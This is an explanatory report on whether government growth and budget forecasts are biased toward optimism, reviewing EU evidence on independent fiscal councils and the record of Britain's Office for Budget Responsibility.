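In the EU, general optimism about next year's budget has become less evident, but some governments are still persistently optimistic. VoxEU's *Good intentions without commitment* describes a study of all 27 EU countries from 1998 to 2020. The average error in the budget balance was close to zero, with optimism in countries such as Italy, Belgium and Portugal offsetting pessimism elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily mean that governments became more honest, because the study covers different countries and years from Frankel's and compares forecasts with the first published outcomes, before later revisions. The study also found that a one-point shortfall in growth worsened the budget balance by about a quarter of a percent of GDP, half of Frankel's estimate.

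Growth forecasts for later years remained too high for longer. Larch, Malzubris and Busse, in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, found that EU governments' three-year-ahead forecasts were about one percentage point too high on average between 1998 and 2019. The bias was smaller without the most extreme errors, such as those from the financial crisis, but it was still sizable in several countries. In France, Portugal, Belgium and Italy, whose debt was above the EU average, budget targets tended to move further away as the target year approached (the comparison leaves out Greece). National and EU officials pay most attention to the next year's forecast, which leaves more room for optimism about later years.

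During the recovery from the euro crisis, the bias in short-term growth forecasts reversed. Cronin and McQuinn (2020), in *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, found that EU governments' forecasts for the current and following year were too pessimistic between 2013 and 2018. Governments had just given independent fiscal institutions a larger role, which may have made their forecasts more cautious. But the European Commission's forecasts were also too pessimistic, which suggests that an unexpectedly strong recovery was at least part of the cause.

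Evidence from after 2019 is weaker because the pandemic and the energy crisis caused large forecast errors that had little to do with what anyone wanted. In South Africa, budget outcomes were worse than forecast from 2020 onward, but this alone can't show that the forecasts were biased. Because of these shocks, Italy's parliamentary budget office (PBO) evaluates the finance ministry's forecasts for 2020–2022 separately from those for 2015–2019. The European Commission's *Forecast Tracker* now publishes data on national and Commission forecasts for 2001 to 2025, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. It calculates errors as the outcome minus the forecast, so a negative growth error there means the forecast was too optimistic.

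Fiscal councils still have doubts about official forecasts. In a 2026 survey by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, only 54 percent of them considered their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, down from 78 percent in December 2025. The network linked the fall to the conflict in the Middle East, so it may reflect outdated forecasts more than motivated ones. The network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) also reports that several councils consider the debt and deficit paths in national plans insufficiently credible, even though the plans formally comply with the EU's current limits on spending growth. This looks more like the old 3 percent problem. The councils made these judgments before the outcomes were known, so they may be wrong.

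The years since 2019 therefore don't show whether governments are still more optimistic than forecasters with no stake. Answering that would require repeating Frankel and Schreger's comparison of official and private forecasts with newer data.

### Strategy, hope or slow learning

This record has several possible explanations. Governments may have deliberately chosen favorable numbers to satisfy a rule or win votes. Officials may have sincerely believed the forecasts because they hoped they were true. Or forecasters in general may have been slow to notice that the economy's trend growth had fallen.

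The evidence that governments biased their forecasts strategically is strongest where crossing a particular number had consequences. Sincere hope would make deficit forecasts too low in general, but it wouldn't explain why they so rarely went above 3 percent. Frankel and Schreger conclude that governments were in effect gaming the EU's deficit procedure, and that a general wish to talk up the economy is a less likely explanation. Budget forecasts were also not overoptimistic before countries joined the euro, which supports this conclusion.

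Frankel raises the possibility that a finance ministry may publish an ambitious deficit target to put pressure on other ministries, knowing that they will probably overspend. The published number would then be a poor forecast even if nobody intended to mislead parliament. The remedy is to publish the target and the forecast separately.

Sincere hope is harder to detect. Frankel argues that wishful thinking has more room when the future is more uncertain, which fits the larger errors in forecasts that look further ahead or are made when the economy is far from its trend. But uncertainty also makes deliberate exaggeration harder to expose, so those larger errors could also be strategic. Forecasts of surpluses give a little more information. In Frankel and Schreger's European data, governments with deficits expected to eliminate almost half of the deficit within a year but eliminated less than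 a fifth. Governments with surpluses didn't expect them to shrink in the same way. Over two years, however, governments expected surpluses and deficits to shrink about equally fast. Hope alone wouldn't produce the two-year result, which looks more like a habit of assuming that budgets return to balance.

Slow learning best explains why private forecasters made most of the same growth errors. It also explains why forecasts could be too high before the financial crisis and too low during the later recovery. Cronin and McQuinn found that recent economic activity influenced growth forecasts, which would happen if forecasters were slow to recognize upturns and downturns. Larch and colleagues report a correlation close to 0.9 between the three-year-ahead and one-year-ahead forecasts for the same year, and suggest that governments adjusted their views only modestly as new information arrived.

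The errors in American revenue forecasts also changed direction, and it is hard to tell whether politics or slow learning was the cause. Frankel cites research showing that the White House budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. The change coincided with a new president, but growth also strengthened in the late 1990s, and forecasters who were slow to adjust would have underestimated revenue whatever their politics.

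Internal forecasts would help show whether a ministry's optimism was strategic or sincere. If its economists privately expected a deficit of 4 percent while the minister published 2.9 percent, the minister chose the lower figure deliberately. If their internal forecast was also 2.9 percent, they may have believed it, or they may have learned which answers were welcome. The distinction matters little for choosing a remedy, because a forecaster with no stake in the budget can correct either kind of optimism.

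## What independent fiscal institutions have changed

Official forecasts tend to be more accurate in countries with an independent fiscal institution, and there is weaker evidence that they are less optimistic. It is harder to show that the institutions caused the difference. Most of the research covers EU countries, where governments created many of these institutions within a few years of each other, just after a financial crisis had produced unusually large forecast errors.

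### Why honest governments may create councils

A government that already wants honest forecasts has little to fear from a council, so it may be more willing to create one. Suppose country H's deficit forecasts are right on average, while country O's are always too favorable by 1 percent of GDP. H sets up a council that does nothing. A researcher comparing the two countries will find that optimism bias is 1 percent of GDP lower in the one with a council. This is the *selection objection*, and it applies to every study of these institutions.

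Selection can also happen within one country. A new finance minister who is tired of missed targets may create a council and, in the same year, tell the ministry to forecast more cautiously. The forecasts would then have improved even without the council. A country may also create a council because its forecasts have just failed badly. Greece created its parliamentary budget office in 2010, shortly after the government grossly underestimated the 2009 deficit. An error that large is usually part bad luck, so the next few errors would probably have been smaller anyway.

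EU law weakens one version of the objection, that the governments that create fiscal councils were already honest. A 2011 directive required member states to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, and later agreements repeated the obligation for euro countries. Of 39 councils operating at the end of 2016, *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) classifies 18, all in Europe, as products of external pressure. A government that creates a council because it has to hasn't shown that it was already honest. But the EU also tightened its fiscal rules and changed its budget calendar in those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of these reforms.

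### Comparing countries with and without a council

The clearest estimate of lower optimism comes from the design most exposed to the selection objection. *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (Beetsma, Busse and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results of the study of 27 EU countries that VoxEU summarized. It estimates how errors in year-ahead budget forecasts for 2000–2018 differed where a council existed, controlling for the growth error, the previous year's budget error, public debt, the strength of fiscal rules, changes of government and the calendar year.

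The paper calculates errors as outcome minus forecast. With the signs changed so that a negative number means a less favorable forecast, the differences are:

| Forecast | Difference with a council (% of GDP) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | −0.59 | 0.20 |
| Revenue | −0.40 | 0.22 |
| Spending | −0.16 | 0.27 |

The difference for the budget balance is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The revenue estimate is borderline, and the true difference for spending could easily be zero. In December 2026 Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, showed these results under the heading "Less optimistic government fiscal forecasts" in the slides *The next decade of the EU’s economic governance framework* (2026).

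That heading overstates what the method can show. Because the facts about councils change little from year to year, Beetsma and colleagues left out *country fixed effects*, which adjust for permanent differences between countries. Without them, the do-nothing council in country H would appear to work. Beetsma and colleagues warn that permanent differences may explain part of their result, and their estimates show that such differences matter. Higher debt goes with less optimistic budget forecasts when country fixed effects are included, but with more optimistic ones when they are left out.

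The estimate also holds the growth error constant. If a council persuades a ministry to lower an inflated growth forecast, the budget forecast improves too, but the −0.59 excludes that improvement. It measures the council's association with everything else that affects the budget error, including tax models, spending estimates and the way the government carries out its budget. Because it includes how the budget is carried out, the gap between forecast and outcome can shrink without a more honest forecast. A government that fears a critical report may cut spending in the middle of the year to meet its original target. That may be good fiscal policy, but it is weak evidence that the target was a realistic forecast when parliament voted on it.

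A less favorable forecast is not always a better one. The average error across the EU was already close to zero in this period. Lowering a forecast by 0.6 percent of GDP makes it more accurate if it was 1 percent too optimistic, but too pessimistic if it was unbiased.

### Following the same countries over time

The 2018 paper by Beetsma and colleagues (published in a journal in 2019) accounts for country H by including country fixed effects. In effect, the method removes whatever affected all countries in a given year, then compares a country's errors in years with a council to its own errors in years without one. A country like H that was honest all along shows no change when it creates a council, so it no longer makes councils look effective.

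The sample again consists of 27 EU countries, with forecasts from 1999 onward. Before any adjustment, forecasts of the *primary balance*, which is the budget balance without interest payments, were less optimistic by about 0.7 percent of GDP in years with a council. Forecasts of growth were less optimistic by a little over 0.1 percentage points. The adjusted estimates are:

| Forecast | Change in optimism bias | Change in average size of error |
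|---|---|---|
| Growth (percentage points) | −0.34 | +0.25 |
| Primary balance (% of GDP) | −0.74 | −1.13 |

Only the −1.13 estimate is statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. The effect is large, about two-thirds of the average error in the sample. The estimate for bias in the primary balance has a standard error of 0.53, so the true effect could plausibly lie between −1.8 and +0.3. When the effect was measured two years after a council existed instead of one, the estimate was −0.64 and significant at the 10 percent level. The paper concludes that forecasts were more accurate and "possibly less optimistic", which is suitably cautious. It found no gain in accuracy for growth forecasts.

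Fixed effects don't help when a minister creates a council and reforms the ministry in the same year. One solution would be an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a country has a council but has no other connection with its forecasts. The paper considers several, including euro membership and the share of old people in the population, and finds none suitable. It relies instead on the idea that good institutions and good forecasts share a cause in deep national preferences, which change slowly, so fixed effects absorb them. This is reasonable for national attitudes to debt, but less so for a change of minister after a crisis.

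### Comparing early and late adopters

Because countries created their councils at different times, those that hadn't yet done so can show what would have happened without one. This design is called *staggered difference-in-differences*. Suppose country A creates a council in 2010 and country B in 2014. Between 2006–2009 and 2010–2013, the average size of A's growth errors falls from 1.5 to 0.9 percentage points, and B's falls from 1.4 to 1.2. B had no council in either period, so its improvement is a rough guide to what calmer times alone would have done for A:

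estimated effect = (0.9 − 1.5) − (1.2 − 1.4) = −0.4 percentage points

A researcher repeats this for each country that creates a council and averages the results by years since creation. The comparison should use countries that don't have a council yet. If A's forecasts are still improving in 2015, comparing B with A would make B's new council look less effective than it is.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) applied this design to 55 European and Latin American countries over 1998–2019. After governments introduced a council, their errors in forecasting growth, revenue and spending shrank by amounts the paper calls "statistically and economically meaningful". Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. The results held with other estimation methods and measures of accuracy.

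This is the best evidence that councils cause some of the improvement, because the design controls for both permanent differences between countries and changes that affected all of them. It still assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in parallel. A reforming minister would break that assumption, and so would a run of bad luck just before a council begins. The delay makes both explanations a little less likely for the budget forecasts, because a minister who wants honest revenue figures doesn't need five years to get them, and bad luck usually passes sooner. But a ministry that started rebuilding its tax models when the council began could produce the same delay.

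The estimates of slow effects also use data from fewer countries than the estimates of quick ones. Lithuania, Malta and Peru, for example, set up their councils in 2015, so data ending in 2019 cover only four years after that.

### Smaller errors and less optimism

Metz and colleagues describe their result as a gain in accuracy, but forecasts can become more accurate without becoming less biased. If a ministry's errors go from +3, −1, +3 and −1 to +1 every year, their average size halves, but their mean stays at +1.

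In the Latin American part of the sample, it is especially doubtful that smaller errors reflect less optimism. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues found that most of the six governments they studied there were not generally optimistic in their budget balance forecasts. A council in such a country could still improve accuracy by catching mistakes in tax models or making the ministry use newer data, but it would have little bias to remove.

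The evidence on direction and on cause therefore comes mostly from different studies. Beetsma and colleagues measured direction in both of their papers, but only the version without country fixed effects gave a clear result. Neither paper compares official forecasts with private ones, so neither can distinguish motivated optimism from optimism that private forecasters in the same country shared. Their adjustment for calendar years removes optimism about the whole EU economy, but not a mistake that every forecaster made about a single country, such as Italy. A stronger test would measure whether the gap between official and private forecasts in each country narrows after a council begins work, using private forecasts finished before the council published its opinion.

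### Outside forecasters who rely on the ministry

Independent forecasters aren't necessarily more accurate than the government. Merola and Pérez compared the budget forecasts of 15 EU governments with those of the European Commission and the OECD for 1999–2007. In forecasts made in the autumn before the budget year, the average size of the error was 1.03 percent of GDP for governments, 1.02 for the Commission and 1.06 for the OECD. By the autumn of the budget year, governments' errors were slightly smaller, at 0.44 compared with 0.49 for the Commission and 0.52 for the OECD. This fits the idea that ministries learn some things about spending and tax receipts before outsiders do.

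The Commission's and the OECD's forecasts also showed political bias, though less than the governments' forecasts did. In election years, governments' forecasts were more favorable by 0.67 percent of GDP, the Commission's by 0.37 and the OECD's by 0.40. When Merola and Pérez estimated the effect separately for each forecaster, the figures were closer together, at 0.51 for governments, 0.40 for the Commission and 0.41 for the OECD.

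Merola and Pérez explain this with a model in which the ministry has private information. An agency that relies only on public data avoids the ministry's bias but lacks that information. If it moves its forecast toward the ministry's, it picks up some of both, because it sees only the final number and can't tell how much of it is knowledge and how much is politics. An appendix to the paper contains a formula for the best compromise. The authors derive it for a Commission that can penalize governments, but the same mathematics applies to an agency that averages its own forecast with the ministry's:

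weight on the ministry's forecast = variance of private information ÷ (variance of private information + variance of political bias)

Suppose private information typically changes the right answer by 0.8 percent of GDP, and politics typically changes the ministry's forecast by 0.4 percent. The best weight for the agency to put on the ministry's forecast is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.16) = 80 percent. If politics then makes the ministry's forecast too favorable by 0.5 percent of GDP, the agency's forecast will be too favorable by 0.4 percent, even though the agency has no stake in the budget and is trying to be as accurate as possible.

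The formula covers only bias that the agency can't predict. The agency could subtract a bias that was the same every year, and since election dates are usually known, it could subtract the average election effect too. The Commission and the OECD didn't do this, which suggests that private information isn't the whole explanation. Merola and Pérez mention other explanations. Governments are shareholders in these organizations and can see and discuss forecasts before publication. The organizations also have few specialists for each country and usually have to explain any departure from the national forecast, so agreeing with it is easier. Surprise spending before elections could also have thrown off everyone's forecasts.

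Most national councils didn't exist in 2007, so these results are mainly a warning to them and not a measure of their performance. A national council may be able to get the tax records behind a forecast, not just the forecast. According to the IMF figures in Lane's slides, 86 percent of the EU's councils have adequate access to information. But an assessor that only checks whether the ministry's finished forecast is plausible is in much the same position as the Commission was.

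### How oversight could work

A fiscal council can reduce motivated optimism most directly by taking the forecast away from the ministry. The growth forecast is a good place to start, because the growth error was the best predictor of the budget error in the 2022 paper by Beetsma and colleagues. When GDP in current prices grew one percentage point less than forecast, revenue growth fell short by about 0.7 points and spending growth by about 0.4. Because revenue reacts more than spending, the deficit ends up larger than planned.

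The VoxEU column argues that councils should produce growth forecasts themselves instead of endorsing the ministry's. It calls refusing to endorse a forecast a "nuclear option", which a council will use only as a last resort. A ministry that knows this can add a little optimism without much risk. The argument is convincing, but the data don't test it, because they group councils that produce growth forecasts with those that assess them. The estimated difference for this combined group was −0.22 percent of GDP with a standard error of 0.18, which is compatible with no effect. It is also smaller than the −0.59 for having any council at all, although the two estimates cover slightly different years. If work on forecasts were what made councils effective, the combined group should show the larger difference. The pattern fits better if councils work in some other way, or if the −0.59 partly reflects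 the kind of country that has one.

Belgium and the Netherlands show why an independent growth forecast may not be enough. Both have long had independent institutions whose forecasts the government must use to prepare its budget. Dutch budget plans have been close to unbiased over the long run, but Belgium's budget balance regularly fell short of its plans, much as Italy's did. A ministry that must use an outside growth forecast can still assume that taxes will rise unusually fast with growth, or that spending will be easy to control. Beetsma and colleagues therefore suggest that fiscal councils might produce the budget forecast too. Only a quarter of the EU's councils prepare forecasts, according to Lane. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a larger role for councils, including producing or endorsing forecasts, but the 2024 reform left their core role broadly unchanged. Independent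 forecasters can also be optimistic, as Britain's record shows.

A council can also work through *public scrutiny*, by making optimism embarrassing for a ministry that still produces its own forecast. This should matter most where the public has nothing else to compare the official figure with. Many organizations publish growth forecasts, so a ministry that strays far from them will stand out even without a council. Fewer publish detailed budget forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues use this difference to explain why their 2018 estimates were somewhat stronger for the budget balance than for growth.

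The evidence on media attention supports the scrutiny explanation more directly. In the 2022 paper, councils that worked on the growth forecast and had a high media impact were associated with budget forecasts less favorable by 0.53 percent of GDP (standard error 0.19). That is more than twice the estimate for all councils that worked on the growth forecast, but the paper doesn't report a test of whether the two estimates differ. Journalists may also write more about councils in countries where voters already care about deficits. In that case, the voters might be restraining the ministry, and the press coverage would reflect their concern.

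*Reputation* works more slowly. A ministry may ignore one critical report, but it will find it harder to ignore a council that has correctly called its forecasts too high several years in a row. Metz and colleagues see this in the slow improvement of budget forecasts, which they read as a sign that sustained scrutiny changes governments' incentives. The timing is plausible. If a council starts in 2010 and comments on the budget for 2011, the first outcome appears in 2012, so by 2015 the public has only four outcomes to judge by. (That wait would be longer than many AI models stay in service.)

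Growth forecasts improved within two years even though the same arithmetic applies to them, so reputation can't be the only mechanism. They may have improved sooner because a council can compare them with private forecasts without waiting for outcomes. EU rules also required euro countries to have an independent body produce or endorse their growth forecasts, so some governments immediately lost part of their control over those forecasts but kept control over revenue and spending forecasts. Both explanations fit the timing, so the delay alone can't establish which is right.

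### Stronger and weaker institutions

Research gives very little help in deciding whether someone setting up a council should put political effort into legal independence, a protected budget, more staff or a good press office. In the 2018 paper, Beetsma and colleagues replaced their simple measure of whether a council existed with measures of legal independence, budget safeguards and other features, and couldn't identify any that mattered more than the rest. They also compared older councils with newer ones, and councils that countries had created on their own initiative with those created under outside pressure, but the samples were too small to give reliable results.

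A rough calculation suggests that such a study could detect only a large difference between strong and weak councils. The estimated effect of having a council on bias in the primary balance had a standard error of 0.53. If half of the councils were strong and half weak, the standard error would be about 0.53 × √2 = 0.75 for each group and about 0.75 × √2 = 1.06 for the difference between them. Strong councils would have to reduce optimism by about 2 percent of GDP more than weak ones for the difference to be statistically significant. That is nearly three times the estimated effect of having a council at all. A failure to find that particular features matter is therefore no evidence that they are unimportant.

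Councils also tend to get several of these features at once. A parliament that gives its council legal independence may also give it money and access to data, and there are too few councils for any statistical method to reliably separate the effects. It may be safer to study the features together. Beetsma and colleagues cite 2017 work by Debrun and Kinda that linked well-designed institutions to more accurate growth and budget forecasts. This supports good design as a whole, but it doesn't show which features to keep if a government will accept only some of them.

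Who appoints a council's members may matter, although the evidence is about fiscal policy, not forecasts. Lane's slides include results from Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis (2024), who call an institution strong if parliament, rather than the government or a related body, appoints and dismisses its governing members. EU countries with such an institution were less inclined to loosen their budgets in booms and tighten them in slumps. Lane also scores the EU's councils from 0 to 3 on their tasks, independence and communication, but doesn't relate the scores to forecast errors, so for now they show only which councils have more protection on paper. Three-quarters of the EU's councils have enough staff of their own for their tasks, but only 39 percent have funding arrangements that last more than one year.

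A council's effect may also depend on the rule it helps to enforce. In the 2018 paper, budget forecasts were more optimistic where fiscal rules were stronger, a much more certain result than any of those for councils. It fits governments' behavior around the EU's 3 percent limit. In a model where a council's effect could vary with the strength of the rules, councils were associated with less optimistic growth forecasts mainly where the rules were weak. The estimate was −0.84 percentage points at zero on the index of rule strength, and it shrank by 0.26 for each additional point. Both numbers are significant only at the 10 percent level, so this may be chance. If it isn't, councils have the least influence on growth forecasts where strong rules give governments more reason to inflate them.

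## The British forecaster that was independent and still optimistic

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes the official forecast for both the economy and the budget. Among fiscal councils, only the Belgian and Dutch institutions have a comparable job, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the MPs who oversee the finance ministry. Since it began work in 2010, the OBR has on average been too optimistic about growth beyond the next year or so. Ministers don't write these forecasts, which suggests that their wishes are not the main cause of the optimism.

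### Why Britain created the OBR

Before 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, prepared the official forecast, which formally belonged to the chancellor, the minister in charge. Some chancellors took much more interest in the details than others, according to *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (Chote, 2024), an essay by the OBR's first full-time chair.

Critics had long suspected that these forecasts were biased in the chancellor's favor. Bourne (2011), in *Ryan Bourne of the Centre for Policy Studies exposes the perpetual over-optimism*, reports that even in the good years from 2000 to 2006, growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.3 percentage points one year ahead and 0.5 points two years ahead. Professional Adviser's *Committee slams 'optimistic' Treasury economic forecast* reports that MPs found the growth forecast in one budget higher than the average independent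 forecast. In that budget, the government also expected to meet one of its fiscal rules by an extremely thin margin. Motivated optimism would produce this combination, but a single budget is weak evidence for it.

A new coalition government launched an interim OBR on 17 May 2010. The OBR later explained that an outside forecaster was supposed to reassure people that the forecast reflected professional judgment and not "politically motivated wishful thinking". When Chote was considering the job, one former Treasury official told him to go for it, but another warned that the new body was probably a cynical ruse to let the chancellor dodge responsibility.

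Much of the forecasting operation stayed the same. The interim body had a committee of three and a staff of eight on loan from the Treasury, according to its first report (OBR (2010)). It also inherited the Treasury's economic model, which dates from the 1970s. The main change was that the chancellor lost the final say, so the OBR is a fairly good test of what independence alone can do. Bourne warned in 2011 that if the old models had an upward bias, the new forecaster would inherit it.

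### Comparing the OBR with the Treasury

The OBR reviewed its first 27 forecasts in a 2023 working paper, *The OBR's forecast performance*. According to a parliamentary answer by HM Treasury, the OBR found that its forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, and about as accurate as those of outside forecasters. Laura Gardiner of the OBR told a House of Lords committee that, excluding the pandemic, its forecasts had also been less biased than the Treasury's, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

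This is the OBR's assessment of its own work, and it compares different periods. The Treasury's record covers the 20 years before the OBR existed, which include the 2008 financial crisis. A comparison that leaves out the pandemic should leave out that crisis too. The OBR's first results were also less favorable. According to Conway's *OBR*, its June 2010 forecast of growth a year ahead missed by 1.4 points, compared with an average miss of 1.3 for the Treasury since 1990, although a single forecast is very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

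The OBR's forecasts were still biased, despite their better accuracy. The *Forecast evaluation report October 2023* (2023) reports that, over the longer record, the OBR has tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. By the 2025 update, its growth forecasts had been too low by an average of 0.4 points one year ahead, according to MNI, a financial news service. Its forecasts five years ahead were too high by 0.7 points, Reuters reported.

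The economy, rather than independence, may explain why short-term forecasts went from 0.3 points too high under the Treasury to 0.4 points too low under the OBR, because private forecasters have also been too pessimistic about the near term since 2010. The gap between official and private forecasts is a better guide to the effect of independence. The MPs' complaint suggests that there was a gap under the Treasury, and the OBR describes its own record as similar to that of outside forecasters. We would expect this if independence had removed motivated optimism but left shared optimism in place, though the evidence for the earlier gap is thin.

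Official borrowing forecasts have remained optimistic since the OBR took over from the Treasury. *Chancellors' responses to economic news*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, compares all the official forecasts for each year since 1982 with the outcome. Under both forecasters, borrowing has tended to end up near the top of the forecast range.

One reason is that the OBR has to take the government's stated policy as given. For example, its forecasts assumed that fuel duty would rise as planned, but chancellors repeatedly froze it. The freeze announced in spring 2024 alone cost about £3 billion in 2024–25. Chancellors have also tended to raise their spending plans when the economy improves. The IFS estimates that if they keep reacting to economic news as their predecessors did, spending in 2027–28 will be 1.6 percent of GDP higher than in the OBR's central forecast. The government, as the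 principal, still influences the forecast through the plans that the OBR must assume.

### Waiting for productivity to recover

The OBR's most persistent error has been about productivity, the amount the economy produces per hour of work. British productivity growth slowed after the financial crisis, and the OBR kept forecasting that it would recover.

Suppose productivity grew by 2 percent a year before a crisis and by 0.5 percent a year after it. A forecaster who thinks the slowdown is temporary might forecast growth of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2 percent over the next five years. The first figure is 0.3 points too high, but the last is 1.5 points too high, and by then the forecast level of productivity is about 4.5 percent above the actual level. A year later the forecaster starts again from the new, lower level and makes the same mistake. This helps explain how the OBR could be too pessimistic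 about the next year and too optimistic about the fifth year.

While Jeremy Hunt was chancellor, the OBR expected output per hour to grow by 1.3 percent a year in the long run, more than double the average rate in the 2010s, according to City AM's *Optimism abounds in OBR forecasts, but just how feasible are they?*. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that this assumption added a percentage point to the OBR's forecast of GDP growth over five years.

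The OBR was slow to revise its view of trend productivity. In October 2025, *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) noted that the OBR hadn't changed that view significantly for eight years. The next month it cut its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 points (*UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*, 2025). It also cut its forecast of GDP growth in 2026 from 1.9 to 1.4 percent. Even then, it still forecast a modest recovery in productivity, with trend growth rising gradually from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

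A cut of 0.3 points a year makes GDP about 1.5 percent lower after five years. The government's revenue was £1,139 billion in 2024–25, so if revenue falls in line with GDP, the loss is roughly £17 billion a year. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the government meets its main fiscal rule by only £15 billion.

The correction may also have come at a bad time, since a forecaster who waits eight years to accept a slowdown can easily accept it just as it ends. Thwaites and Christensen thought the latest data, if anything, contained some good news about productivity. By October 2026 GDP had grown faster than the OBR expected, and the OBR judged that the improvement would last. But it left its forecast for medium-term underlying productivity growth unchanged and called that judgment highly uncertain.

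### Outside forecasters made similar errors

*The Missing Link*, a note from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), reports that most forecasters made the same mistake about productivity. It attributes the errors largely to their habit of expecting growth to return to its average without properly analysing what was happening to productivity. No chancellor could set the assumptions of all these forecasters, so this looks much more like shared optimism than motivated optimism.

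The OBR's June 2026 evaluation gives a more detailed comparison for one year. The table shows errors for growth in 2024 and for the budget balance in 2024–25, with positive numbers meaning that the forecast was too favorable:

| Years ahead | Growth, OBR (points) | Growth, outside average (points) | Budget balance, OBR (% of GDP) | Budget balance, outside average (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
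| 1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| 2 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2.1 |

(The OBR's five-year figures come from a scenario it published in July 2020, because it made its last official forecast before the scale of the pandemic was clear.)

Everyone was far too optimistic about the budget. But in forecasts made two years ahead, the OBR was too optimistic about growth, while the average outside forecaster was almost exactly right. The OBR thinks this may be because it expected inflation of only 0.9 percent in 2024, while outsiders expected 2.4 percent and the actual figure was 2.5 percent. It therefore probably missed some of the damage that persistent inflation did to growth.

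This gap shows that the benchmark test can mislead. The forecaster had no stake, and a wrong view of inflation is enough to explain the gap. But if a finance ministry had forecast growth 0.8 points above the private average, an evaluator might suspect that the minister had pressured the forecasters. One year's gap is weak evidence of motive, and even a persistent gap could come from a peculiarity of the forecaster's models.

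The OBR's optimism also didn't depend on which party was in power. Its March 2023 forecast, under a Conservative government, was too high for 2024, and its October 2024 forecast, under Labour, was too high for 2025, when growth was 1.4 percent instead of the predicted 2 percent. Some analysts had complained that the October forecast underestimated how much Labour's extra spending would boost the economy. Growth then fell short of the forecast by about as much as the entire boost the OBR had allowed for. The OBR cautions that one year's result isn't conclusive, but raising the forecast to satisfy these critics would have made it less accurate.

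Similar errors could still be bad luck that hit everyone. The pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset every forecast made before them. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the productivity errors, which went in the same direction for years before the pandemic.

### The missing £65 billion

In March 2024, a few months before a general election, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25. It borrowed £152 billion. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026), by a professional body for accountants, uses the OBR's June 2026 evaluation to divide up the gap. The following table shows the spending pressures that the Treasury hadn't disclosed separately from other policy changes:

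| Source of the gap | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue from a stronger economy in cash terms | −19 |
| Higher debt interest | +18 |
| Spending pressures not disclosed to the OBR | about +10 |
| Other policy changes after the forecast | about +15 |
| Revenue overestimated for other reasons | +21 |
| Spending underestimated for other reasons | +20 |
| Total | +65 |

The economy made almost no difference overall, because higher inflation and earnings raised revenue about as much as inflation and interest rates raised the cost of debt. Total revenue was close to forecast only because this extra revenue offset a £21 billion overestimate.

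The largest part of the gap, £41 billion, came from the OBR's models and judgment. The OBR overestimated corporation tax by £9 billion, mainly from small companies, and income tax and national insurance by £7 billion, mainly because self-employed people and others who file their own tax returns paid less than expected. It also expected government departments to underspend their investment budgets by more than they did, a mistake it had already made for the previous year. These assumptions are obscure, and few chancellors would think of interfering with them.

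Nearly all of these errors made the forecast too favorable, but one year doesn't show a bias. Three years earlier, the OBR made a larger error in the other direction, overestimating borrowing in 2021–22 by about £109 billion. Large errors can also offset each other in the total. The July 2020 scenario underestimated 2024–25 spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion, so its borrowing figure was only £36 billion too low.

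When the OBR prepared its March 2024 forecast, the Treasury knew that departments faced about £10 billion of extra spending pressures but didn't tell the OBR. After the election, the new government raised departments' budgets to cover these and other pressures, £22 billion in all. The evaluation therefore counts the increase as a change of policy, although part of the need for it existed before the OBR published its forecast. Adjusting for policy changes would also remove the evidence that the principal had left these pressures out.

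The omission made the government's finances look better shortly before an election, whether or not anyone intended it to. The OBR had a legal right to the information, but it could not easily ask for figures it didn't know existed. Although the OBR controls its own conclusions, it depends on government departments for their spending plans and for the individual tax and spending forecasts, which its staff then question and combine.

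Full disclosure would have improved the forecast, but borrowing would still have exceeded it by about £55 billion. One resulting recommendation was to let the OBR explicitly forecast that departments will overspend, as it already does for underspending. This would reduce its dependence on official plans even when the Treasury is hiding nothing.

### Whether a better model would help

Three Oxford forecasting specialists, Castle, Hendry and Martinez, make the sharpest criticism of the OBR's methods in *Expert Comment* (2026). They blame the productivity errors on how the inherited model handles lasting shifts in the economy. After such a shift, the model's forecasts keep heading back to the old trend until someone updates it. Updating it is slow because a single shift can affect many connected equations, and collecting enough data to estimate the new relationships can take years.

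Castle and colleagues propose a method that relies much more on recent experience. It bases its forecasts on averages over the previous two years, with an adjustment for how the economy moves over time. They tested it with the data forecasters had at the time. Before the pandemic, it forecast productivity substantially better than the OBR from about five quarters ahead. When they extended the test to 2025, the OBR fell further behind at longer horizons. This is good evidence that the errors weren't just bad luck, since a fairly simple method could have avoided part of them.

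It is weaker evidence that the OBR should use this method for everything, because the published comparison is for productivity, where we now know that the trend shifted and stayed low. Relying on recent data works less well when a shock is temporary. Suppose productivity falls by 3 percent in one year and rises by 1 percent in the next. The two-year average is −1 percent, which would be far too low a forecast for the following five years if the fall was a one-off. Castle and colleagues' method is more sophisticated than a plain average, but any method has to treat a new shock as either temporary or lasting before anyone knows which it is.

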